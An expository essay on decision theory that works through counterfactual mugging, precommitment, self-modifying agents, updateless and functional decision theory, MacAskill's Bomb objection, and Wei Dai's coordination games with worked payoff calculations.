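The extra option of binding oneself in advance helps in Satan's Apple, a version of the earlier puzzle about infinitely many offers. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the penalty for accepting infinitely many is 10. If she can't bind herself, she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself at the start to accept only the first ten, she would get 1 − 1/1,024, or about 0.999.

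Meacham generalizes the conclusion that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne drew from such puzzles: a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. This principle would protect causal decision theory from the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument as well as from these puzzles, since causal agents miss the million only if they can't bind themselves in time. Meacham rejects the principle for much the same reasons that he rejects the parallel one about agents who can't choose at random.

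If being unable to bind oneself is no excuse, one can look for a theory whose followers don't need to bind themselves. Meacham sketches cohesive decision theory, under which an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do. Schmied considers it the academic theory closest to the LessWrong ones. It involves the same general rule as Schmied's great commitment, but in Meacham's version following the rule is rational.

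### When the agent has to commit

Causal and evidential agents stop being willing to commit at different points in counterfactual mugging. To see what each could gain by committing, suppose Omega copies the agent on Monday, tosses the coin on Tuesday and tells the agent on Wednesday that it landed heads. Omega forecasts perfectly by running the copy through everything the agent will go through, including any offer of a binding contract. The agent gets only one chance to sign, and the payoffs are those of Dai's version, including the starting balance of $100.

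Signing on Sunday will cause the copy to be one that pays. Signing therefore has the value calculated earlier for the policy of paying, which is $5,050, compared with $100 for refusing, so both a causal and an evidential agent sign.

On Monday evening the copy already exists. Let q be the probability that Omega will forecast payment. A causal agent holds q fixed, because nothing it does now can affect the copy:

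- signing: ½ × $0 + ½ × ($100 + q × $10,000) = $50 + q × $5,000
- not signing: ½ × $100 + ½ × ($100 + q × $10,000) = $100 + q × $5,000

Signing loses $50 whatever q is, so the causal agent refuses, even though Omega hasn't tossed the coin yet. An evidential agent treats its own signing as evidence that the copy will sign too, so it sets q to 1 if it signs and 0 if it doesn't. This gives it the same figures as on Sunday, so it signs. On Wednesday, after the coin has landed heads, both agents refuse.

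| Offer made | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, before the copy | Signs, expecting to gain $4,950 | Signs, expecting to gain $4,950 |
| Monday evening, before the toss | Refuses, expecting to save $50 | Signs, expecting to gain $4,950 |
| Wednesday, after heads | Refuses, saving $100 | Refuses, saving $100 |

The same figures imply that the contract will not hold if the agent can cancel it for less than $100. A causal agent that signs on Sunday would pay up to $50 on Monday evening to get out of it, and up to $100 on Wednesday. An evidential agent would not want to get out until Wednesday, when it would also pay up to $100.

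### Rewriting oneself

An agent that can edit its own decision procedure could rewrite itself once to pay in every counterfactual mugging from then on, instead of signing a separate contract for each problem. But a causal agent would make an exception for predictors that copied it before the rewrite. Suppose one predictor copied it in March, another will copy it in May, and in June each will ask for $100 under the rules above. The agent rewrites itself in April, before either coin falls. A rule to pay the May predictor is worth $4,950 to it, because the new code will be in the copy. A rule to pay the March predictor costs it $50, because the agent can't change the old code in that copy. By causal standards, the agent should therefore rewrite itself to pay the May predictor and refuse the March one, although the two requests may be identical except for the date of the copy.

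LessWrong users call the rewritten agent "Son of CDT", where CDT stands for causal decision theory. It treats each prediction made before April as a causal agent would, so it differs from an agent that judges every policy from the prior. Further rewriting can never correct this, because the same comparison applies each time.

For an evidential agent, the limit depends on what it knows. In April it would still include the March predictor in its new code if it hadn't learned how that coin landed. If it already knew that the coin had landed heads, it would leave that case out, for the same reason it would refuse to sign on Wednesday.

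### "Commitment theory"

Schmied thinks that much of the resistance to updateless theories would go away if their supporters stopped presenting them as theories of rational choice. He starts from blackmail by a good predictor, where everyone agrees that one should commit in advance not to pay. Because many situations are like this, one might as well commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and work out the details later. Schmied says this general commitment is good by definition. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would study when people should force their future selves to be irrational.

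After the ride out of the desert, someone who has made this commitment stands at a cash machine, thinking that paying is irrational and wishing they could walk away. They pay anyway because they have become someone who pays. Schmied claims that such people act as functional decision theory recommends, without having to believe that they can change the past or that other realities exist. He grants that they also need a theory of what follows from a choice, but treats the dispute between causal and evidential theories as separate.

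The definition of the great commitment does not guarantee that making it is good. The commitment covers paying both the May predictor and the March one, and by causal standards it is good to commit now to paying the first but bad to commit now to paying the second, even though the agent would have liked to commit before March. Schmied answers that the difference hardly matters for human beings, since nobody has yet predicted them closely enough to tell someone who will make the great commitment from someone who will adopt functional decision theory. This is plausible for people, but it depends on their circumstances and doesn't follow from the definition. The proposal also leaves open what happens when the other party has made commitments of its own.

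Schmied tests the idea on a version of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. A predictor, now dead, has left two boxes. The right one holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. The predictor put a real bomb in the left one if he foresaw that the agent would choose the right one on seeing a bomb in the left. He was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent now sees a bomb in the left box. Beforehand, committing to the left box carries a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, while committing to the right box makes hours of cleaning all but certain. An agent who prefers that tiny risk to the cleaning should commit to the left box, and will then have to open it and die. Schmied says whether a human could keep such a commitment even when it means death is an empirical question.

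What the great commitment covers can depend on the details of the prediction. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a case in which Omega's coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely. Omega first lets the agent watch some practice tosses, then asks for $10 after heads or offers $100 after tails. In one version, Omega considers what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice tosses. The agent would then have wanted to commit to paying only if, given those tosses, the probability of heads (p) was below 10/11, because that is when 100 × (1 − p) exceeds 10 × p. In the other version, the agent's chance of the $100 is the probability that it would pay, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen. The agent should then ignore the evidence, as Omega does, and pay regardless of which tosses it saw, because its policy for any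 one set of tosses also affects its prize after every other set.

Wei Dai objected in the comments that Schmied was asking people to give up the fight over the word "rational". Dai considered that fight more important than making the recommendations easier to accept. He saw no sense in conceding that people should force their future selves to be irrational before ruling out a more elegant account, in which they simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied replied that he meant the framing as a way to start conversations and doesn't think it works in the end, because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions. He also offered to call commitment a second facet of rationality. Dai still worried that the framing would win converts quickly but cause lasting confusion about the concept of rationality.

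Whether paying at the cash machine is rational is more than a verbal question. Someone who believes it is irrational has a reason to look for a way out of the commitment, so the commitment has to be strong enough to stop them. They would have no such reason if they believed that paying was rational.

### Successors that an agent would leave alone

Demski and colleagues turn this difference into a test. They say an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if agents with those properties trust their successors to keep them. Causal decision theory fails this test because a causal agent would turn itself into a one-boxer before the prediction in Newcomb's problem if it could.

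They then prove that UDT 1.1, which picks a whole policy from the prior, passes under one assumption. For any policy π that includes acts of self-modification, let eff(π) be the policy that produces the same outward behaviour without them. Where π has a robot rewire itself, eff(π) has it pretend to do so and afterwards behave as the rewired robot would. The assumption, which they call policy fairness, is that the environment responds only to outward behaviour, so that two policies with the same eff have the same expected utility:

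E(U | π) = E(U | eff(π))

The agent can choose the policy eff(π) directly, so it can get anything it would gain by rewriting itself just by following that policy. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, though it may be indifferent. The assumption rules out a predictor who pays agents for having edited their code or fines them for the programming language they run on.

The authors find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every act in advance, so there is no later self that the agent has to trust. A realistic agent will have to work out some of its later choices when it gets to them, and it should be able to trust itself without knowing what those choices will be.

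UDT 1.0, which chooses only the act for the observation it has received, comes closer to this. But it can coordinate badly with the choices it would make after other observations, and would then have a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. Demski and colleagues first rule this out by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also judges each act in that policy to be at least as good. The proof works with this assumption, but they call it bold and unjustifiable because it comes close to assuming that the agent approves of its own decisions.

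Their last theorem replaces it with several narrower assumptions. The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0 without knowing which acts will result. Each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation and can't trigger further modifications. The agent must also expect its later choice to be at least as valuable as the best one available. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They present all these proofs as sketches. They add that an agent with limited time to think may begin with nearly arbitrary beliefs, in which case what it would have committed to at the start is a poor guide.

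### Paying for other reasons

An agent might hand over the $100 for reasons other than commitment, and those reasons can lead to different choices in other cases. It may care about what happens in the tails branch for its own sake, even though it knows that it is in the heads branch. Nesov excluded a real counterpart who collects the prize, but an agent can have preferences about worlds that are merely possible. If it gives a dollar there more than 1% of the weight it gives a dollar here, the $10,000 outweighs the $100. Such an agent would pay regardless of when the copy was made, even if someone had built the agent after the toss and immediately told it the result. An agent that relies on commitment wouldn't pay in that case, because it never had a chance to commit.

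Another agent might suspect that it is the simulation Omega uses for its forecast. Suppose Omega runs the simulation only after tails, and the simulated agent cares about the real one's balance. Then even a causal agent deciding in the moment should pay if the chance that it is the simulation is more than 1 in 101. This reasoning departs slightly from Nesov's story, in which Omega is honest, because Omega would be telling the simulated agent that the coin had landed heads when it hadn't. It also gives the agent no reason to pay a predictor that forecasts in some other way, such as by proving theorems about the agent's code.

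An agent may also distrust updating. If it might be one of several copies or simulations, choosing in the moment requires self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about which instance it is. The competing rules for forming these beliefs have strange consequences, and some of these rules lead an agent to accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money overall. An agent that gives up updating for this reason doesn't consider what it promised, or what it would have promised if warned in time.

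## Choosing from the prior without having committed

In UDT 1.0, Wei Dai's 2009 theory, an agent that receives an observation works out which response to it is best as judged from the prior, and gives that response. The agent doesn't need to have promised anything, or even to have known that the problem might come up. Dai presented the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* as a design for a computer program. The design shows how an agent can pay Omega while knowing how the coin landed.

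### The agent as a program inside the world

Dai calls the agent's decision procedure S. S takes an input X, a string that encodes all of the agent's memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y, the decision. To choose, the agent asks what would follow if S returned Y on input X rather than some other output Z.

Any program that runs S on input X will get Y back, so the choice settles what happens in every such program. It also settles what happens in programs that run a differently written procedure with the same outputs as S. The connection can be partial. For example, another procedure might return only the first bit of S's output.

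Dai treats the physical world as one more program, with S running inside it. Since the agent may not know which program describes its world, it has a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3, ..., and a utility function over the ways they might all run. If its preferences about one candidate don't depend on what happens in another, the utility function reduces to a prior that gives each program a weight, and a utility for each way that program could run.

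For each possible output Y, a part of the agent that Dai calls its "mathematical intuition" estimates how the programs would run if S returned Y on input X. The agent then returns whichever Y gives the highest value of

Σ P_Y(E1, E2, …) × U(E1, E2, …)

Here E1 is a possible run of P1, E2 is a possible run of P2, and P_Y is the probability the mathematical intuition assigns to the whole combination if S returns Y. The agent never revises the weights of the programs. It uses the input only to identify which runs of S it is deciding for.

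The mathematical intuition is a placeholder for a theory that Dai didn't have. An agent that can read all of P1 may still be unable to work out what P1 does. How to assign probabilities to unanswered mathematical questions was an open problem, and so was how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

### Counterfactual mugging as a program

In simplified notation, Dai's world program for counterfactual mugging looks like this:

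```
world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin is heads and S("heads") is "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin is tails and forecast(S, "heads") is "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

The agent gives world(heads) and world(tails) a weight of one half each. Suppose it now receives the input "heads". It looks for every place where the output of S on "heads" makes a difference. The program runs S directly in world(heads), and Omega's forecast in world(tails) depends on what S would return. The input hasn't reduced the weight of world(tails), so the agent counts both.

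Next the agent needs to estimate how accurate the forecast is. Suppose the mathematical intuition gives a 90% chance of the forecast "pay" if S pays, and a 20% chance if S refuses. Paying is then worth ½ × $0 + ½ × ($100 + $9,000) = $4,550, and refusing is worth ½ × $100 + ½ × ($100 + $2,000) = $1,100, so the agent pays. If it thought the forecast did not depend on S, with a 20% chance of "pay" either way, paying would be worth $1,050 and it would refuse.

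### How the effects of updating return

Dai's second example shows that an agent that never revises its prior can still behave as though it learns from experience. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, which come out one at a time. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for the draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. The balls can come out in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, all weighted equally, and the input to S is the list of colours so far.

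Suppose the first ball is red. An agent that updates discards the orders that begin with white, doubles the weight of the others and answers 4/9, because four of the nine remaining balls are red. Dai's agent discards nothing. But in the 1,814,400 orders that begin with white, nothing runs S on the input "red" or predicts what it would return, so those orders contribute the same amount whatever S answers. Of the orders that begin with red, 806,400 continue with red and 1,008,000 with white. If S answers p, the part of the total score that depends on this answer is

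806,400 × log₂(p) + 1,008,000 × log₂(1 − p)

This expression is highest when p = 806,400 / 1,814,400 = 4/9, the same answer that updating gives. Doubling the weights would double the expression without changing the best p.

In this theory, updating is a shortcut that works for the urn, as choosing in the moment did for the umbrella. It fails in counterfactual mugging because Omega's payment in one branch depends on its forecast of what the agent would do in the other.

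### Predictions that came before any chance to commit

Paying is the right output for Dai's agent, but Schmied regards it as irrational. Unlike an agent that relies on precommitment, Dai's agent doesn't need to do anything beforehand.

The difference matters most when the predictor already has the information it needs. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case called retro blackmail. A researcher has obtained the original source code of a wealthy AI system. She can release a virus that will cost her and the system $150 million each, unless the system pays her $100 million to deactivate it. She will release it only if she is confident that the system would pay. After she gets the code, but before she decides, the system can rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay. She knows this and takes it into account.

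A causal agent turns down the chance to rewrite itself, just as it wouldn't rewrite itself to pay the predictor that copied it in March. If the researcher releases the virus anyway, an agent that can't pay loses $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a causal agent might pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite if it is certain its copy would also decline. Dai's agent reasons that its copy will reach the same conclusion because it runs the same procedure. If that procedure refuses to pay, the researcher will foresee this and won't release the virus. The agent therefore refuses to pay, even without the rewrite.

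This protection holds only to the extent that the agent's output is logically connected to that of the researcher's copy. Suppose the copy runs an older procedure that would have paid, and a later code change produced the present agent. The new procedure's output then doesn't determine the old one's. If the virus arrives, the new agent may do best by paying, for the same reason that the causal agent would.

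### Whether selecting a policy can do worse

Soares and Fallenstein separate two ideas in Dai's theory. The first is policy selection, and the second is that a choice settles the output of every instance of the same procedure.

Their argument for policy selection is short. An agent that selects policies can always act as if it had updated, because updating and then choosing is itself one of the available policies. An agent that updates can't always act as if it had selected a policy. They conclude that whenever the two methods recommend different acts, policy selection does better. In the notation used earlier, if g is the policy that an updating agent in effect follows, then

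max over f of V(f) ≥ V(g)

because g is one of the policies f that the agent compares.

Another of their blackmail cases shows how large the difference can be for an evidential agent. The agent believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that will cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the agent perfectly, sends a letter asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The letter explains all this. Once it arrives, an evidential agent reasons that paying would mean there is no scandal, so it pays, expecting to lose $100 million instead of the $150 million it would expect to lose by refusing.

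The comparison is very different when made from the prior. A policy of paying costs $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, and the agent still loses $150 million in the remaining 0.4%, for an expected loss of $100.2 million. Under a policy of refusing, the agent loses money only from the scandal, for an expected loss of $0.6 million. An agent that follows the better policy refuses when the letter comes, even though under that policy the letter proves there is a scandal.

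Yudkowsky and Soares add an argument about information. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold, for the same reason that it declined to look inside the opaque box in Schwarz's example. An agent that acts as it would have committed to act doesn't need the blindfold, since it can look and still take one box. It may have other reasons not to look. In the earlier example of the weather and the two boxes, it wouldn't look out the window, but only because the predictor rewards agents for not checking.

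The inequality is sound, but because V is an average over the prior, it shows only that policy selection never does worse on average. If the coin lands heads in counterfactual mugging, the agent that selects policies ends up $100 poorer than one that updates, with no later gain to make up for it.

The result also depends on how the agent evaluates policies. Ahmed devised a betting problem that Schwarz extended with a coin toss. In the extended version, a causal agent that selected whole plans would earn less than one that chose step by step, because it would ignore the predictor's foresight when calculating V.

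Finally, the outcome may depend on something other than the agent's policy. In an exchange about *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a critic imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in functional decision theory. A defender answers that one can invent such a world to disadvantage any theory, so these problems are unfair. This is reasonable, but it limits the claim to problems in which the outcome depends on what the agent would do and not on how it decides.

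### Ignoring observations and choosing counterfactuals

Retro blackmail shows that policy selection isn't enough by itself. Soares and Fallenstein note that a causal agent that selects policies still pays in this case, because it assumes it can't influence the researcher's copy. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give a way to distinguish the parts of the theory.

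A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. MacDermott and his colleagues add a second layer of nodes, called mechanisms, which determine how each variable responds to its causes. The mechanism for the agent's act D is the agent's decision rule, written D̃. In problems with a single decision, this rule is the agent's policy.

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor responds to the agent's rule, so a chain of arrows leads from D̃ to the prediction. Another arrow leads from the prediction to D, since the agent sees what the predictor did. The payoff U depends on both the prediction and the act. Three ways of computing expected utility then differ as follows, where "do" means setting a variable from outside and letting the change spread only to its effects:

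- evidential, with updating: E(U | D, observation)
- causal, with updating: E(U | do(D), observation)
- causal, without updating: E(U | do(D̃))

If the agent compares whole rules but also conditions on having seen the million, the prediction can no longer vary. A change in D̃ then affects the payoff only through D, and a rule of taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. To act as it would have committed to act, the agent must choose a whole rule and also ignore the observation when comparing rules. This is why MacDermott and colleagues prefer the word "updateless" to "policy selection". With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, they put the gain from acting this way at $979,010, since an agent that takes both boxes whatever it sees can expect $11,000 and one that leaves the thousand behind only when it sees the million can expect $990,010.

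The choice of counterfactual is a separate matter, and a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code shows it most clearly. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent imagines changing only its own act, its twin cooperates with some fixed probability p. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1. If it imagines that the shared code gives a different output everywhere, the comparison is between 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. There is nothing to observe in this problem, so ignoring observations makes no difference. MacDermott and colleagues call the second kind of counterfactual functional, and they combine the two distinctions into six theories:

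| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, updateful | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal, updateful | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Functional, updateful | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Evidential, updateless | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Causal, updateless | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional, updateless | One box | One box | Cooperate |

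The updateless causal agent takes one box because, in these graphs, its rule is a cause of the prediction. When the predictor works from an earlier copy, as in retro blackmail, the rule and the copy are effects of a common cause. The agent is then in the same position as with its twin, and reasons the same way.

The updateless evidential and functional theories give the same answer in every case in the table. MacDermott and colleagues think the evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute for the functional one. An agent can use correlations it has observed to make the estimates the evidential theory requires. The functional theory requires knowing what would follow if a piece of code gave a different output everywhere, and nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to discover that by experiment.

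### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory belongs in the last row of the table. Its central notion is subjunctive dependence, which links two things that would differ together because they depend on the same function. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048, have this link even though neither affects the other. If both also happen to be pink, there is no such link between their colours. The agent's rule is

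FDT(P, G, x) = the act a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

where P is a probability distribution, G is a graph of logical as well as causal dependence, x is the observation and V is the payoff. The agent doesn't condition on x. As in Dai's theory, x only identifies which output the agent is choosing.

Taken literally, the formula selects a response to one observation, as UDT 1.0 does. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that compares whole policies, which is closer to UDT 1.1, but say the difference doesn't matter for the problems in their paper. For simplicity, MacDermott and colleagues treat the theory as choosing a whole policy.

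An agent using the formula has to suppose that a mathematical function returns something other than what it actually returns. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory, though they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsity may be a contradiction. Schwarz objects that in mathematics anything follows from a contradiction, so if functional decision theory in fact recommends one box, supposing that it recommends both would imply that the opaque box is empty and also that it holds a million. He asks why the agent doesn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is at least possible. The comparison with mathematicians is also weaker than it looks, because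 they are unsure whether the conjecture is true, while an agent may be able to work out what its own procedure returns.

It is also hard to decide which predictions depend on the agent's procedure. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She doesn't run anything like the agent's procedure, so on the natural reading an agent following functional decision theory should treat the link as only a correlation and take both boxes. Defenders of the theory could accept this, as Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill. But MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her forecasts.

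He also doubts that there is always a fact about which procedure a physical object runs. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign before its answer exactly when ours does not. It computes something different from ours if the sign means "negative" there too, but the same thing in different notation if the sign means "positive". If only interpretation settles which procedure the calculator runs, then only interpretation settles whether a predictor has run the agent's procedure, and the theory gives no definite advice.

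### The Bomb case

MacAskill's best-known objection, which uses the case that Schmied later adapted with a glitter bomb, would remain even if someone solved these problems. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a live bomb, and an agent who takes it will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right. If she predicted Left, she left that box empty. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

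MacAskill argues that under functional decision theory, the agent should take Left. The calculation from the prior supports this if the simulated agent also saw a bomb. Let L be the loss in dollars from burning to death, and suppose the agent takes Left for free whenever Left is empty.

| Policy on seeing a bomb | If the predictor is right | If she is wrong | Value from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
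| Take Left | Left is empty: $0 | Burns: −L | −L × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Take Right | Pays: −$100 | Left is empty: $0 | About −$100 |

The policy of taking Left is better as long as L is below $10²⁶. If the agent values its life at $10 million, the policy's expected cost is a thousandth of a trillionth of a cent. But the agent is now looking at the bomb and must choose between losing $100 and burning to death.

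MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act will yield, it should take the act that yields the most. Taking Left violates this principle, as do paying Omega after heads and paying the driver once the hitchhiker is safely in the city. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay because it is rational, and not out of gratitude or honesty, has therefore already given up the principle. But the loss in Bomb is so great that few people want to accept where the same reasoning leads.

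In the comments on MacAskill's post, Demski replies that a decision problem should come with a reliable way of putting agents into it. In Bomb, almost every agent that would take Left finds an empty box, and almost every agent that would take Right has to pay. Demski wants to evaluate agents on this whole arrangement, including the outcomes that the problem mentions but the agent no longer faces. By that measure, taking Left is optimal under the probabilities that define the problem.

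The agent in front of the bomb can still take Right, whereas a gambler can't take back the stake once the dice have landed. Defenders omit this important difference when they compare the agent who burns to a gambler who took excellent odds and lost.

Another commenter on the post pointed out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would take Left, so a bomb would mean that the predictor had made a mistake. The prediction also wouldn't have depended on how the agent responds to a bomb. Taking Right when there is a bomb would then have an expected cost of $100 × 10⁻²⁴, compared with L × 10⁻²⁴ for taking Left, so an updateless agent would take Right like everyone else.

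If the simulation did see a bomb, the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. Suppose it cares only about itself, whichever instance that is. It can reason that it loses nothing by either choice if it is the simulation, but taking Left will kill it if it is the real agent, so it should take Right. Dai's theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function is defined over how whole programs run and doesn't single out one instance as "me". The agent has to care about the real agent's $100 even if it is the simulation. Someone who is selfish in this way might still have wanted to commit to Left before looking, but that brings back the question of why a commitment they never made should bind them.

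### What counts as doing better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their theory mainly by arguing that people who follow it get more of what they want. They add that it would be strange to hide decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter for fear that she might adopt the correct theory and do worse. MacAskill replies that this confuses a criterion of rightness with a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate is the criterion of winning, but players follow rules of thumb such as not bringing out the queen too early. Causal and evidential decision theory are criteria for acts, but someone who asks which theory a daughter should follow is asking for a procedure. The right procedure depends on the world she lives in and would probably be a collection of rough rules, since nobody can carry out the calculations that any of these theories require.

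Demski makes the claim more precise by saying that an updateless agent gets the highest expected utility as judged from its own prior. MacAskill objects with the example of someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and now knows that they prefer hummus. He says that, judged from the prior, they should choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski answers that the agent uses its prior to evaluate policies. Suppose the person had thought it 60% likely that they would prefer avocado, and that the sandwich they prefer has a utility of 1 and the other has a utility of 0. "Always choose avocado" then has an expected utility of 0.6, and "choose whichever I turn out to prefer" has an expected utility of 1, so the updateless agent chooses hummus. The objection fails for the same reason that Dai's agent gives sensible answers about the urn.

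Schwarz's objection about results is harder to dismiss. As he said of the transparent boxes, which agents do better depends on whether one compares people in the same situation or also counts how often they get into it. A commenter argued that the situations where functional agents do worse are either impossible or less likely than those where they do better. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish functional agents often do better on average. But he thinks a more suitable test is to compare results within each of a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face it. He admits that he can't prove this test is the right one, and neither side has an argument for its own standard that the other must accept.

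He also gives a case in which the population is less favourable to functional agents. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. So by functional standards he should have children. A causal agent with the same father would reason that he already exists, so he would have no children and live more happily. The functional agent's choice does look best from a prior in which his own existence is still uncertain. Whether he has done better than the causal agent depends on whether it makes sense to count the life he would otherwise not have had as a benefit.

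### Judging acts and dispositions separately

MacAskill proposes evaluating everything by its expected utility, including acts, dispositions and rules, and accepting that the verdicts can differ. He calls the causal version Global CDT. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though the right disposition is to cooperate, for instance because other people can tell what disposition one has. He makes the same point about blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker. He rejects the description "rational irrationality" because it is the act that is irrational, while the disposition that produces it is rational.

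This preserves much of what makes updateless theories attractive. A traveller with the right disposition gets the ride and pays for it, and nobody has to reason about impossible mathematics. It also preserves the judgement that taking Left in Bomb is a terrible act.

But if we judge a disposition by what acquiring it would cause, the proposal has the same limit as causal precommitment. The predictor in Bomb died long ago. Becoming a person who takes Left can't change what she put in the boxes, so there is no longer any causal reason to become one. The same holds for a system whose code the blackmailer already has. In both cases, Dai's theory still gives different advice from the causal standard to an agent that shares its procedure with the simulation or the copy.

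## Whether instances of one agent need an explicit joint policy

Sharing a decision procedure with a copy helps when both should do the same thing, as in the prisoner's dilemma between identical twins. In 2010 Dai found a simple game in which it is a disadvantage. He had assumed that an agent that picks the best output for each input, taking into account its logical connections to other instances, would follow the best overall policy. The game is a counterexample, so he revised UDT 1.0 into UDT 1.1.

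### The numbering game

Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each copy its number. Each copy must choose option A or option B without communicating with the other. If they choose different options, each gets $10. If they choose the same one, neither gets anything. Both copies want the total to be as large as possible. There are four policies:

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Total for both copies |
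|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two of the policies are optimal. Dai didn't think the game was difficult, but he wanted to know whether an agent could solve it just by working out what its own output implied about the other copy's output.

Under the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an output on "1" determines what happens wherever the procedure runs on "1". Copy 2 runs it on "2", so copy 1 has to work out what its own output would suggest about the procedure's output on "2".

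Let *a* be the probability that copy 2 outputs B if copy 1 outputs A, and let *b* be the probability that copy 2 outputs A if copy 1 outputs B. For copy 1, A is worth $20 × *a* and B is worth $20 × *b*. The letters are only labels, so copy 1 has no reason to think *a* is larger than *b*. If it treats the other copy as a coin toss, both probabilities are one half. *Functional Side Effects*, a forum post on the limits of treating an agent as a function from inputs to outputs, points out that any reason for one copy to choose A is equally a reason for the other to choose A, so they will probably match, which puts both *a* and *b* close to zero.

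Copy 1 faces a tie either way. If it breaks the tie alphabetically, so does copy 2, and they get nothing. If each breaks the tie at random, they choose different letters half the time, and their expected total is $10.

### Choosing the whole policy

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the mathematical intuition of UDT 1.0 as M(X, Y, E). This is the probability that the programs the agent cares about run in the combination of ways E if the agent returns output Y on input X. In UDT 1.1 there is also a set I of input-output mappings, or policies, that the agent might be following, and M takes a whole mapping f instead of one input and one output. If U(E) is the utility of E, the value of a mapping is a sum over all the combinations E:

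EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest value without using X, and then returns f*(X). As McAllister notes, an agent that remembers f* never has to calculate another expected utility.

In the numbering game, a mapping specifies what both copies do, so M no longer has to estimate how one copy's output relates to the other's. The table gives the values of the four mappings, two of which still tie at $20. Suppose the agent lists the mappings alphabetically as AA, AB, BA and BB, with the output on "1" first, and picks the first one with the highest value. Both copies run this code, so both choose AB. Each copy looks at its number only after making this choice, and then copy 1 outputs A and copy 2 outputs B.

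The copies pick the same letter in UDT 1.0 because they use the alphabetical rule to choose between letters. In UDT 1.1 they use the same rule to choose between policies, so both select the same policy, which assigns a different letter to each number. Neither copy needs a self-locating probability of being number 1.

### A bad policy that confirms itself

Coordination can also fail without a tie. In another game, an agent sees how a coin landed and then asks for either $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have asked for if the coin had landed the other way. If the two requests differ, the agent gets nothing. The best policy is to ask for $20 whatever the coin shows, and UDT 1.1 always chooses it.

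A UDT 1.0 agent that sees heads is choosing only its output on "heads". Its simulated twin sees tails, and UDT 1.0 contains no rule that the two outputs must agree. Suppose the agent treats the twin as independent and gives probability p to its asking for $20. Then

- asking for $20 is worth $20 × p
- asking for $10 is worth $10 × (1 − p)

so it asks for $10 whenever p is below one third. Judging from the prior doesn't help. If the coin had landed tails, the agent would have been paired with a simulation that saw heads, and the payoffs would have depended on the same two outputs in the same way.

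At p = 20%, for example, the agent expects $4 from asking for $20 and $8 from asking for $10. The twin reasons identically, so both ask for $10. A more accurate mathematical intuition would then lower p towards zero, which makes asking for $10 look even better. The agent's beliefs end up accurate, but it gets $10 when it could have had $20.

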